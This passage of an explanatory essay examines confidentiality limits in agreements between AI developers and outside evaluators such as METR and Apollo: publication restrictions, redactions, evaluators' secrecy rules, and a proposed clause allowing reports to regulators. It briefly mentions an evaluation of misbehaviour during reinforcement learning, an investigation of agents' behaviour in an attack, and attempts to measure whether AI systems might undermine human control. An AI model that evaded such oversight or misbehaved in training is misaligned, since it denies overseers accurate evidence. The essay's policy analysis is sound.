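Under its terms, Apollo also can't publish important information from an OpenAI employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. The restriction on publishing protects OpenAI against rumours and misunderstandings. But an engineer who told Apollo about four unreported runs would probably also need to point Apollo to the logs, and Apollo would need access to them.

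Limiting an evaluation's scope can keep more from the public than redacting the report, because evaluators can't report on records they never see. METR's first assessment under the November agreement covers misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful actions. Mowshowitz points out that none of the four evaluators will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. He and the three former researchers think the agreements fall short of Sam Altman's September pledge to give evaluators employee-level access. OpenAI presents the agreements as a first phase that fulfils its commitments under the White House accord.

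Evaluators also have secrecy rules. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) quotes an instruction to staff: "Don't comment on labs based on non-public info." Staff shouldn't even confirm that METR has no access to a model, because that could reveal which models it can access. A METR researcher who knows from confidential work that a developer's claim is wrong can't simply correct it on social media, so outsiders can't treat METR's silence as agreement.

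METR has still published unwelcome conclusions under these rules. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic could redact non-public information from the review, but METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether the findings depended significantly on the redacted material.

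METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), its report on the Hugging Face attack, includes a similar statement. It says that, except where noted, OpenAI redacted nothing further that was important to the report's conclusions. Two METR employees and Greenblatt had spent a total of six days on OpenAI's premises. The statement covers only what OpenAI removed from the report, not what the three might have found with more time.

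If an evaluator publishes a report that is too critical, the developer may not invite the evaluator back. This risk matters to METR because it depends on developers for access to their models. SB 53 doesn't protect evaluators from this, and a developer could end the relationship without giving a reason.

### When is confidentiality justified?

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it could help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Anthropic therefore shows evaluators the evidence and lets them publish reasoned conclusions. This argument is fair, because if METR couldn't keep secrets, no developer would give it access, and the public would have neither the evidence nor an outsider's opinion of it.

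But conclusions are a poor substitute for evidence when experts disagree about what the evidence means. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control, and that companies rarely make structured claims that an auditor could confirm or refute. She therefore thinks people can't develop safety standards if they have to rely on evaluators' opaque judgement.

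When METR assessed how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's work, it wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and its staff disagreed about some of the estimates. Another expert might have read the same data differently, but couldn't see it. Readers would have lost much less to the redactions if METR had only been confirming that a model answered 62 of 100 questions correctly.

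The case for secrecy is much stronger for methods than for results. Describing how Anthropic sped up its research could help a competitor do the same, but a competitor would learn very little from knowing that the central estimate was just below two. The details of a jailbreak test might help attackers, but publishing four more refusal rates would reveal nothing dangerous.

Regulators can receive evidence that would be too dangerous to publish. SB 53 already makes the Attorney General consider trade secrets and public safety before passing an employee's report to other officials. Developers could give evaluators a similar route by adding a sentence to their contracts, such as this invented one:

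> Nothing in this agreement prevents the evaluator from telling a regulator, in confidence, about a suspected breach of the law.

A federal securities rule forbids companies from using confidentiality agreements to stop people reporting possible violations to the Securities and Exchange Commission. A similar clause in an evaluator's contract would let the evaluator report missing evaluation runs without breaking the contract, though the developer could still choose a different evaluator for its next model.
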